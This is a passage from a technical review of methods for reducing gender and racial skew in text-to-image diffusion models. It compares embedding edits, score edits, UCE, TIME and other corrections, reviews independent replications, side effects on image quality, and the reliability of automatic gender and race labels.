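The weight w depends on the unfinished image. Once the image fits "a male CEO" better, w rises and pushes the image further that way, so it ends up clearly male or clearly female. If w is fixed at ½, nothing pushes the image to either side. At any one noise level, the equal-weight average of the two scores is the score of a distribution proportional to √(p_m p_f), which favours images that are plausible under both descriptions.

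The formula also shows how a skew works. With π = 0.96, an image that fits both versions equally well has w = 0.96, and the weight favours women only when the image fits "a female CEO" more than 24 times as well. A good correction would change π and leave the dependence on the image intact. An embedding edit can't directly control either, because it only changes the denoiser's input. This is why an embedding can be equally similar to the male and female versions of a prompt and still produce mostly men, as Wang and Specia observed. It may also explain the oddly neutral firefighters that Fu and colleagues got from *FairImagen*'s projection before they added random variation.

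Wang and colleagues conclude that the score is a good place to edit concepts. They assume that an image splits into independent parts, one determined by gender and another by everything else in the prompt. Its probability is then a product of separate factors. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is a sum of gradients, so gender makes its own additive contribution to the score. To replace that contribution, they compute

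s_edit = (I − Π)s(original) + Πs(new),

where Π projects onto the gender direction. For a concept with two values, one direction is enough: the difference between the scores for "a man" and "a woman". It has to be computed again for every unfinished image. When they replaced the gender part of "a portrait of a mathematician" with that of "person", a prompt that had produced almost only men produced both men and women.

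The theory fails when the visible signs of one concept depend on the other. The paper's example is sex in deer and humans, since antlers mark a male deer but not a man. The same problem can arise with a profession if the generator draws different uniforms for men and women. The method is also slow. When it uses two prompts to find the direction, it needs five noise predictions per step, compared with two in ordinary guided generation.

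"Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models" proves that a few prompts are enough to find a concept's directions in the score. It warns that this "may not hold for other representations", but does not show that editing the text embedding fails. In Gandikota and colleagues' test on professions, Concept Algebra did worse than UCE, which is equivalent to an embedding edit except for its effect on the empty prompt. Setting a separate edit strength for each profession seems to have helped more than the choice of representation.

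### Where the skew arises

Most of the evidence about where a skew began shows either that a component contains the skew or that changing the component corrects it. Both are easy to show, but neither establishes that the skew began in that component.

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, followed differences between prompts through image generation. They took captions containing "person" or "people", made versions with "woman" and "man", and generated images from all three versions using the same noise. The table gives the cosine similarity between the neutral version and each gendered version for 418 captions, first for the embeddings and then for the final latents, the compressed images that the denoiser produces.

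| Stable Diffusion | Embedding, feminine | Embedding, masculine | Final latent, feminine | Final latent, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.755 | 0.782 |

The neutral version was always closer to the masculine one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias starts in the text embedding and persists through image generation, and recommend correcting the embedding first.

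The figures for versions 2.0 and 2.1 make that conclusion less certain. The difference in their embeddings is only 0.002, about a tenth of that in version 1.4, but the difference in their final latents is about as large as in version 1.4. Either a tiny bias in the embedding has a large effect, or the denoiser adds bias of its own. We cannot tell which by comparing the cosine similarities, because they come from two different spaces and do not share a scale. A final latent also reflects everything that came before it, so it does not isolate the denoiser's contribution.

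In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues sorted pictured objects by whether the prompt named them and whether the attention map of any noun in the prompt covered them. In most of the datasets, named objects appeared about equally often with men and women, but unnamed objects did not, even where no noun's map covered them. On a scale from 0 (only with women) to 1 (only with men), aprons scored 0.33 and tennis courts 0.63 in version 2.0. The denoiser seems to fill in a scene to match the gender of the person in it. However, the experiment used maps only for nouns, and the end token also carries information about gender, so some of these objects may still come from the text.

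Mansi and colleagues cite the 2025 journal version of this work, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion*, for the claim that gender bias is present in the cross-attention layers regardless of the text. The 2023 version instead suggests that the bias comes from the text.

*LightFair* measures the relationship between embeddings and images most directly. For 80 occupations, the researchers compared each prompt's embedding with the average CLIP embeddings of male and female images for that occupation. They used the difference between the two similarities to measure how far the embedding leaned toward one gender. They then generated 500 images per occupation and found that occupations with a larger lean generally had a larger gender gap in their images. This extends Wang and Specia's result from the direction of the skew to its size.

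The second claim in *LightFair* is that the denoiser amplifies the lean. For six occupations, the paper measures how much closer the neutral prompt's embedding is to one gendered prompt's than to the other's, and measures the same difference for the average embeddings of the generated images. The difference is larger for the images. But similarities between two texts and between two sets of images have different typical ranges, so the larger number need not mean a larger skew. The image measure also depends directly on the proportions of men and women in the images. If 96% of the pictures for "a CEO" show men, their average embedding will be close to the average for "a male CEO", whatever caused that share.

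The same paper includes a theorem that equal distances in the embedding space are equivalent to equal frequencies in the images. Its proof assumes that the probability of each attribute depends only on distance, and that attribute and occupation are statistically independent. The second assumption means that "nurse" carries no information about gender, which is false for a biased generator. The theorem therefore cannot show that a neutral embedding is enough to make this denoiser produce equal frequencies.

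The experimental results are better evidence for correcting the text side. In *LightFair*, fine-tuning the text encoder while leaving the denoiser unchanged lowered the gender imbalance score, where 0 means equal frequencies, from 0.73 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 in version 2.1. Much of the skew can therefore be corrected from the text side, at least for prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a CEO, a person". For 30 occupation prompts taken from a web dataset, the score in version 1.5 fell only from 0.61 to 0.48. These results don't show where the skew originates, because a shifted embedding can also compensate for a bias in the denoiser.

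*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DiffLens, shows that a denoiser can be skewed without any text. One of the paper's two models generates faces without a prompt or a text encoder. It was trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs, and produced roughly three men for every seven women.

Shi and colleagues looked for the features responsible with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations at the denoiser's narrowest layer as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They estimated how strongly each feature affected a gender classifier, then scaled or shifted the most influential ones. The imbalance in the face model fell from 0.226 to 0.002 on the Fairness Discrepancy scale. When they instead picked units by how active they were, without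 the autoencoder or the estimate of influence, the imbalance fell only to 0.190. They could also reverse the ratio to about seven men for every three women by changing the features more. Some features corresponded to short hair or a moustache. A feature for side poses affected both gender and age, because the model often drew older men from the side.

The same approach also removed most of the gender skew in Stable Diffusion, but that result is weaker evidence of where the skew originates, because the features at that layer of a text-to-image model already contain information from the prompt. Mansi and colleagues describe these features as "independently responsible" for the bias, but only the face model result supports that claim, and it comes from a different model trained on different data.

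Chuang and colleagues' results seem to suggest that the denoiser also contributes to the gender gap. Their matrix cut the distance between male and female prompts by about 70%, but it cut the gender gap in the images, as measured by CLIP, by only 14%. However, the two figures measure different things, because the distance is between prompts that specify a gender, while the images come from prompts that don't.

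The limited number of noises near the boundary does not explain the difference. In the normal-distribution model, a profession with 83% men that lost 70% of its lean would end up with about 61% men, but the annotators' labels imply an average of about 76% for the dominant gender after the edit. So either the matrix removed much less of the neutral prompt's lean than of the distance between the pairs, or the denoiser restored some of the lean. Measuring where the neutral embeddings moved would help tell which.

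Gandikota and colleagues got 50 men in 100 images for "person", so the version of the denoiser they tested seems to have no strong general preference for drawing men. Any skew toward men that it adds must be tied to content, such as a building site or a uniform. Researchers could test this by starting an image with the prompt "a construction worker" and switching to "a person" once the scene has taken shape. If the finished images still showed mostly men, the association would be coming from the unfinished image.

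### When the edit takes effect

An edit can apply to only some of the denoising steps. *LightFair* uses the original text encoder for the first quarter of denoising and the corrected one for the rest, so the original encoder sets up the overall composition and the corrected one influences who appears in it.

The researchers justify when they switch to the corrected encoder with a proof that denoising recovers coarse structure before fine detail, treating occupation as coarse and gender as fine. This is only partly convincing, since hair length and build are fairly coarse features, but their tests support the timing. Switching earlier sometimes added irrelevant objects to the picture, and switching late left the imbalance about as large as it was without any correction.

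The mixture formula explains why late corrections fail. Early on, the unfinished image fits a man and a woman about equally well, so w is close to π and the prompt's lean strongly influences the result. Later, the image might fit a man 1,000 times as well as it fits a woman. Changing π from 0.96 to 0.5 then lowers w only from 0.99996 to 0.999, and the picture stays male.

Chakraborty and colleagues' method for making men and women pose alike fits this timing. It switches to the requested gender only after the layout has formed, and the image still almost always shows that gender. It seems that gender can still be changed for some time after the layout has formed.

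TIME and UCE could also be applied during this period. Each is equivalent to multiplying the embedding by a matrix P, so a provider could compute P once, keep the original weights, and start applying P after the first quarter of the steps. The strength would need to be retuned because the edit would act over fewer steps and guidance would affect it differently.

### Generators that update the text along with the image

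The argument about starting noise does not depend on cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also turn random noise into pictures, so a fixed edit can still move the boundary between noises that lead to men and noises that lead to women. However, the identity W(Pc) = (WP)c holds only for the linear layer that first processes the text vectors in both models. P could become part of that layer. After that, each block mixes the text vectors with information from the image and applies nonlinear operations to them, so a matrix in a later block receives a vector that depends on the unfinished picture, rather than c or Pc.

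An embedding edit needs no new derivation in the newer design, although later blocks may weaken or strengthen it. A closed-form edit of a later block has to specify what should happen to a word whose vector changes with the noise and the step. TIME and UCE have exact solutions only because that vector is constant in the older design.

Text also enters FLUX by two routes. T5, a language model trained on text alone, supplies the sequence of token vectors, while CLIP supplies only a pooled vector that adjusts the blocks as a whole. A correction computed for CLIP's token vectors would therefore miss the main route. A transformer denoiser is not an obstacle in itself. Gaintseva and colleagues could apply EquiSteer to SANA, whose denoiser is a transformer, because it keeps separate cross-attention layers.

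Tests on these newer designs partly support embedding edits. *LightFair* reports that fine-tuning the text encoder also works for Stable Diffusion models with a transformer denoiser. *FairImagen*'s results on Stable Diffusion 3 support a fixed edit less strongly, because most of the improvement came from the random variation and the projection did little by itself. On FLUX.1, Chakraborty and colleagues kept the requested gender more reliably by averaging the denoiser's predictions than by averaging embeddings, so changing only the input has limits there too.

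## What independent tests show about balance and side effects

The researchers who introduced the calibration matrix, TIME and UCE each reported a smaller gender gap after their own edits. Other teams have since tested the same methods, nearly always to compare them with a new method of their own. *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) has one of the broadest comparisons, covering UCE and three other corrections on eight professions in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its 2025 supplement adds results for 35 professions. Most of the independent tests found that the edits improve gender balance, but the size of the improvement varied, and one test found almost no effect from UCE.

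### The gender gap on one scale

The table gives each result as d, the average distance from an even gender split. If every image shows the same gender, d is 0.5. The percentages come from the unrounded figures.

| Method | Tested by | Professions | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration matrix | Chuang and colleagues (own method) | 20 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Calibration matrix | Gandikota and colleagues | 36 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 18% |
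| Calibration matrix | He and colleagues | 4 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 32% |
| TIME | Orgad and colleagues (own method, separate edits) | 35 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 51% |
| TIME | Orgad and colleagues (own method, joint edit) | 35 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 16% |
| TIME | Gandikota and colleagues | 36 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 34% |
| TIME | He and colleagues | 6 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 57% |
| UCE | Gandikota and colleagues (own method) | 36 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 67% |
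| UCE | Park and colleagues | 36 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 52% |
| UCE | He and colleagues | 6 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 47% |
| UCE | Kim and colleagues' supplement | 35 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 36% |
| UCE | Mansi and colleagues | 4 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 27% |
| UCE | Kim and colleagues | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1% |

The conversion is approximate for two studies. Park and colleagues use a score that runs from 0 to 1 and probably equals 2d, and Mansi and colleagues average a classifier's probabilities instead of counting labels. In the BiasMap paper, UCE reduced the gap by 58% on the paper's own scale.

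Rivals sometimes got better results than a method's inventors. Both later tests of the calibration matrix found a larger reduction than Chuang and colleagues had measured with CLIP. For TIME, He and colleagues found a slightly larger reduction than Orgad and colleagues, who developed it, had reported for separate edits. Gandikota and colleagues found twice the reduction that Orgad and colleagues had reported for a joint edit.

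Every later figure for UCE is lower than the original 67%. One likely reason is that UCE is harder to run well, because it depends on a search for the right edit strength for each profession. A team that uses UCE only as a comparison has less reason to check that this search ended properly. The edit itself may also have differed. In an appendix, Mansi and colleagues describe UCE as changing only the value matrices, although the published method changes the keys too. If they ran it that way, their edit was probably weaker than the original.

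Gandikota and colleagues published no counts for race, but three later papers did, and their results for race agree more closely than those for gender. UCE reduced the racial imbalance by 63% in Mansi and colleagues' test, 57% in the BiasMap test and 55% in Park and colleagues' test with short prompts. All three used automatic labels, which are much less reliable for race than for gender.

Studies also differ in how often the unedited generator produces women. The supplement's test copies the design of Orgad and colleagues' test of TIME, with the same five wordings and 24 images for each. But in Orgad and colleagues' test, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced women in 29% of the images for lawyers and 85% for teachers, while in the supplement's test, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced women in 13% and 67%.

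The guidance scale changes the result even when the weights are identical. Eunji Kim and colleagues generated 1,000 images per profession at each of five guidance scales and found that weaker guidance made the more common gender less dominant but also made the images match the prompt less closely. Differences of a few points between rows of the table therefore mean little.

### Why UCE seemed to do nothing

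Gaintseva and colleagues report the most damaging figures for UCE in their comparison with EquiSteer. The gap is 0.403 in unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.400 with UCE and 0.051 with EquiSteer. Their caption does not explain the dagger on the UCE column, but the same eight UCE figures appear with the same dagger in a paper by Eunji Kim and colleagues, which explains that Kim's team produced them by running the official code. Gaintseva and colleagues repeated these figures, so the two tables contain only one measurement of UCE.

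Kim and colleagues measured UCE's effect on professions that were not on its edit list. The standard list has 36 professions, including CEOs, doctors and nurses. According to the supplement, they removed any that were also among their eight test professions before running the edit, to make the comparison with other methods fair.

The table shows the rarer gender's percentage of 1,000 generated images per profession and of the generator's training images. Kim and colleagues chose these professions because the generator exaggerates the skew in its training data by roughly ten percentage points or more.

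| Profession | Rarer gender | Training images | Unedited | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | Women | 15.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Doctor | Women | 40.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Pilot | Women | 30.4 | 15.0 | 24.4 |
| Technician | Women | 31.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fashion designer | Men | 24.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Librarian | Men | 25.6 | 19.4 | 29.7 |
| Teacher | Men | 37.0 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| Nurse | Men | 11.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

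In the unedited model's images of nurses, the share of men is 10.5 points below the 11.2% in the training images. UCE raised the share of the rarer gender only for pilots and librarians and lowered it for the other six occupations, although Kim and colleagues write that UCE and the other trained methods raise it.

The result still matters, because no provider can list every job that users might type. Chuang and colleagues' matrix reduced the gap by 14% for professions not used to build it, while UCE reduced it by 1%. The two figures come from different generators and professions, but they support the claim that a general matrix covers unlisted words better than an edit list does. They do not show that UCE fails at the professions on its list, though a reader of EquiSteer's table would probably think so.

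In the test on 35 professions, by contrast, UCE changed the balance too much. The share of women rose from 3% to 89% for CEOs and from 2% to 97% for farmers, and fell from 98% to 3% for nurses. The more common gender switched in 28 of the 35 professions. UCE's search is supposed to stop near an even split, so either the search failed or its result did not carry over to the wording of these prompts.

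The prompt "A photo of a CEO" produced 2.7% women in one test, and five other wordings produced 89% women in the other. The different wording is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Kim and colleagues probably used two edited models, one with CEO on its list and one without, but the supplement does not include the list for the larger test.

### Image quality and agreement with the prompt

Eunji Kim and colleagues also generated images for 30,000 captions of everyday photographs. They used a CLIP score to measure how well each image matched its caption, and CMMD, a distance between sets of CLIP image embeddings, to measure how far the images as a group differed from real photographs. Gaintseva and colleagues later added the row for EquiSteer.

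| Method | CLIP score (higher is better) | CMMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.42 | 0.532 |
| Fair Diffusion | 26.03 | 0.586 |
| Fine-tuned text encoder | 25.61 | 0.783 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 24.97 | 0.900 |
| UCE | 18.10 | 1.240 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 26.56 | 0.509 |
| EquiSteer | 26.63 | 0.519 |

UCE's CLIP score fell by 31%. In Gandikota and colleagues' own stress test, the score fell by 33% when they removed 500 artists, but by only 4% when they removed 100. An edit of about 30 professions should be well within the safe range.

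Other tests of UCE do not show this collapse. In Mansi and colleagues' test, the similarity between image and prompt, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.6155 both before and after the gender correction. If they used the usual conversion, the drop that Kim and colleagues found would be from 0.632 to 0.591 on this scale, which would be easy to see. But their prompts were different and covered only faces of people in four occupations. Park and colleagues used captions of scenes without people, and found that UCE changed the images noticeably but did not ruin them.

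The search in Kim and colleagues' run may have kept adding to the edit after the professions had passed an even split. That would fit the reversals in the 35-profession test, and very strong edits would also affect ordinary captions. It doesn't explain why the eight unlisted professions hardly moved on average, since "CEO" and "doctor" are closer to the edited words than a caption about a giraffe is. The low score may therefore be due to a fault in one run, which needs repeating before anyone treats the score as a property of UCE.

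UCE's gender edit had side effects in Mansi and colleagues' test. The distance from real portraits (FID) rose from 120 to 133, and similarity to the unedited model's images was 0.787, the lowest of the seven methods tested. Some of that change is intended, because a picture that switches from a woman to a man should look different. But CO-ALIGN balanced the genders much better and still had a similarity of 0.951.

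### Incoherent images

Mansi and colleagues compared how often corrected generators produce images that don't show the requested occupation, and plotted this rate against class imbalance. The calibration matrix, a fine-tuned text encoder, UCE and Interpret Diffusion all reduced the imbalance but produced many more of these failed images than the unedited model. Only CO-ALIGN did well on both measures. The paper's text gives no rates for the individual methods, so the results are more useful for ranking the methods than for estimating how often each one fails this way.

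The researchers used LLaVA, an openly released vision-language model, as the judge and told it the prompt for each image. Naming the prompt probably makes the model more likely to accept a doubtful image, which would lower the rejection rates for every method. But if the model associates nursing with women, it might reject a man in plain clothes more often than a woman. A correction that produced more men would then look less coherent even if every picture was clear. Having people check the rejected images, separately for men and women, would settle this.

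The sharp rise in unrecognisable images with UCE is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's unchanged score for how well images match their prompts. That score should fall, unless most of the rejected images are clear portraits that merely lack signs of the occupation.

Incoherent images can also distort the measurement of balance. Mansi and colleagues average a classifier's probabilities for each gender. Suppose a damaged generator makes only men, but a fifth of the faces are so unclear that the classifier gives each gender a 50% probability. The average is then 90% male, and the gap from an even split falls from 0.5 to 0.4, although the generator has not produced a single woman.

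### Prompts that state a gender

Gandikota and colleagues did not report how UCE handles prompts that specify a gender, but the supplement includes these results. For each of the eight professions, Kim and colleagues generated three sets of 100 images for "a photo of a female [profession]" and "a photo of a male [profession]". The table gives the average share of images that showed the requested gender. The figures for EquiSteer are from Gaintseva and colleagues.

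| Method | Woman requested | Man requested |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 99% |
| Fair Diffusion | 91% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned text encoder | 98% | 95% |
| Interpret Diffusion | 100% | 65% |
| UCE | 99% | 87% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 99% | 97% |
| EquiSteer | 99% | 99% |

Most of UCE's errors came from two professions. "A male nurse" produced a man in only 54% of images and "a male fashion designer" in 74%, while the other six professions averaged 95%. Orgad and colleagues had found a loss about half as large for TIME.

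With UCE, 97% of the images for "a photo of a CEO" showed men, but only 89% of those for "a photo of a male CEO" did. If both tests used the same edited model, the edit had disturbed the word "male" itself. That would be a serious side effect because the word appears in prompts about many other things.

Kim and colleagues' own method edits the prompt embedding, and its results depend on which tokens are edited. For each image, they pick a gender at random and compute a direction by subtracting the embedding of the empty prompt from that of "female" or "male". When they added the "female" direction to every token's vector, prompts for a man produced mostly women. When they added it only from the end token onwards, neutral prompts still produced the chosen gender, and prompts that specified a gender mostly produced the specified one. The prompt's words come before the end token, so the vector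 for a word like "male" is unchanged.

This may also help explain why the calibration matrix weakens explicit prompts, as Lian and colleagues found. The matrix multiplies every token's vector, so it changes "male" along with "doctor". Nobody seems to have tested the calibration matrix on the end token alone.

### Other wordings and scenes with two people

Most tests use one sentence pattern, which can make their results misleading. For example, Kim and colleagues' method reduced the gap across eight professions from 0.403 to 0.167 when the prompt was "A photo of a" followed by the profession. The 35-profession test in the supplement is meant to check that methods generalise to prompts such as "a painting of a lawyer" or "a lawyer laughing". Calculated from the figures in its table, the average gap was 0.323 without the method and 0.317 with it. The share of women among CEOs was 39% in the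 main test but 6% across the five other wordings.

The two tests cover different sets of professions, but both include CEOs, nurses, teachers and librarians. For teachers, the main test found an almost even split, while the wider one found 63% women, close to the unedited model's 67%. The correction seems to depend heavily on the sentence used as the prompt.

UCE had a larger effect across wordings, but the effect was inconsistent. Teachers averaged 49% women, but the standard deviation between the five wordings was 32 percentage points, so some wordings must have produced mostly men and others mostly women. Assistants also averaged 49%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Sampling error with 24 images per wording accounts for only about 10 points of each deviation. TIME's results for designers also varied widely between wordings, and UCE's correction was weaker when Park and colleagues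 added a setting to the prompt.

EquiSteer is the only correction here that has been tested on a wide range of longer sentences. Gaintseva and colleagues tested it on 13 templates without adjusting the method to them. The table gives the average gap.

| Prompts | SDXL, unedited | SDXL, EquiSteer | SANA, unedited | SANA, EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five short paraphrases | 0.376 | 0.100 | 0.457 | 0.100 |
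| Four long descriptions | 0.333 | 0.120 | 0.444 | 0.049 |
| Four sentences with two professions | 0.262 | 0.045 | 0.295 | 0.155 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the method still works when prompts are reworded. The last row is harder to interpret, because CLIP gives each picture a single label, even when it shows two people. If a generator always drew a male CEO beside a female nurse, CLIP might label half of these pictures male and half female, and the gap would be zero. This may be why the unedited generators look more balanced on such prompts. A useful test would label each person separately and record their profession.

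TIME, UCE and the calibration matrix have no comparable results for scenes with two people.

### Comparisons by rival researchers

Every repeat test of gender balance in the table at the start of this section comes from researchers presenting a method of their own, who chose the professions, the settings and the figures to highlight. Their measurements could still be accurate, and the better results for TIME and the calibration matrix suggest that the testers were not simply careless.

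In Kim and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, their method and Fair Diffusion both had an average gap of 0.167. For Stable Diffusion 2, the main paper compares their method only with the unedited model, and reports that the gap fell from 0.444 to 0.362. The supplement gives Fair Diffusion's average on the same generator as 0.175, so Fair Diffusion balanced the images much better, although it followed explicit prompts less well.

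*FairImagen* also did worse when a rival group tested it. Fu and colleagues had reduced the gap to 0.22 in a Stable Diffusion 3 pipeline. Gaintseva and colleagues ran the publicly shared code, which uses SDXL, with the sentence pattern that *FairImagen* was built for. They chose the settings with *FairImagen*'s own procedure and still measured a gap of 0.372, or 0.382 with 28 denoising steps instead of 10. They don't give an unedited figure for this set-up, but SDXL's gap in their main test was 0.381, so the correction may have had hardly any effect. They did not repeat the test on Stable Diffusion 3, so the change of generator could explain the worse result.

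The *EMMA* benchmark comes closest to a neutral test. It includes UCE and measures demographic side effects, but it studies edits that remove a concept rather than balance one. No published test by researchers without a competing method seems to compare TIME, UCE and the calibration matrix on the same professions, wordings and generator. Such a test would not take much work, because the edits take minutes and the code for UCE is public.

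### How reliable the labels are

Most of these studies use CLIP to count men and women, and CLIP also guides the tuning of TIME, UCE and *MIST*. An edit tuned this way could produce balanced counts from CLIP without looking balanced to a human observer.

The available checks of CLIP's gender labels are mostly reassuring. Gaintseva and colleagues had two members of their lab label 600 images without knowing which came from the corrected generator. CLIP agreed with each of them on 97% to 100% of the gender labels. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, 40 people looked at sets of ten images and counted the rarer gender. Their counts gave a gap of 0.341 for the unedited generator and 0.155 for the corrected one, while CLIP's gave 0.403 and 0.167. Chuang and colleagues' annotators instead found a larger gap than CLIP did. None of these checks included images from a generator edited with TIME or UCE,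 where blurred or damaged faces could make CLIP less accurate.

CLIP is far less reliable for other attributes. The table shows how often CLIP agreed with GPT-4o on about 1,600 images per generator and attribute, half of them corrected with EquiSteer.

| Attribute | SDXL | SANA |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Age | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| Eyeglasses | 67.8% | 87.1% |
| Race | 59.5% | 45.7% |
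| Body type | 54.1% | 56.0% |

CLIP classified as white only 5% of the people in SANA's images whom GPT-4o labelled white, and often classified the others as Latino or Asian. The same error may affect Kim and colleagues' results. CLIP classified half of the CEOs generated by unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 as Latino and only 9% as white, which is hard to believe because the model is known for the opposite skew.

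GPT-4o is better at classifying race, but it isn't neutral. Its labels matched one annotator's on 95% of the images and the other's on 83% to 86%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on about 80%. The comparison also leaves out images that GPT-4o marked as uncertain, which for race were about a fifth of the total. Leaving them out would hide any increase in faces of unclear race that a correction produced.

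Gaintseva and colleagues conclude that CLIP understates EquiSteer's improvements. Most of their results support this, but for age on SANA, the improvement was slightly larger when measured with CLIP (76%) than with GPT-4o (74%). CLIP tends to understate improvements because unedited generators mostly produce images of white people, and CLIP fails to recognise many of them as white. This makes the original skew look smaller than it is.

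Changing the classifier can reverse a result. By CLIP's labels, EquiSteer moved the share of people with eyeglasses in one set of SANA images 7 percentage points closer to an even split, but by the labels of BLIP-VQA, a model that answers questions about pictures, it moved the share 9 points further away. BLIP-VQA's labels are more credible because they matched GPT-4o's on 97% of SANA's images for this attribute.

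Mansi and colleagues use FairFace rather than CLIP for their counts, so the classifier is separate from the generator. But FairFace was trained on photographs and may make different errors on generated faces. The researchers report no comparison with human labels, so the accuracy of their figures for race and age is uncertain.

### What a balanced count can hide

Images can show a nearly even gender split overall even when individual professions are heavily skewed. Combining all the images that Kim and colleagues generated for the eight professions with unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives 47% women and a gap of 0.03, even though nearly all the CEOs were men and nearly all the nurses were women. The average gap for the separate professions is 0.403. *FairImagen*'s result on SDXL shows the same effect, with a gap of 0.098 for the combined images and 0.372 for the professions taken separately.

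Gaintseva and colleagues' human annotators found women in 42% of SDXL's images before the correction and 39% after it. Those are shares of 50 images across all eight professions, about six from each, so they are weak evidence of whether any profession became more balanced.

A classifier that must label each person "male" or "female" can also hide faults in individual images. Kim and colleagues show people generated with Fair Diffusion who have both breasts and a moustache, and everyday scenes in which a cat or giraffe has partly human features. The classifier will assign the person to one group, and the totals for the two groups may still be equal.
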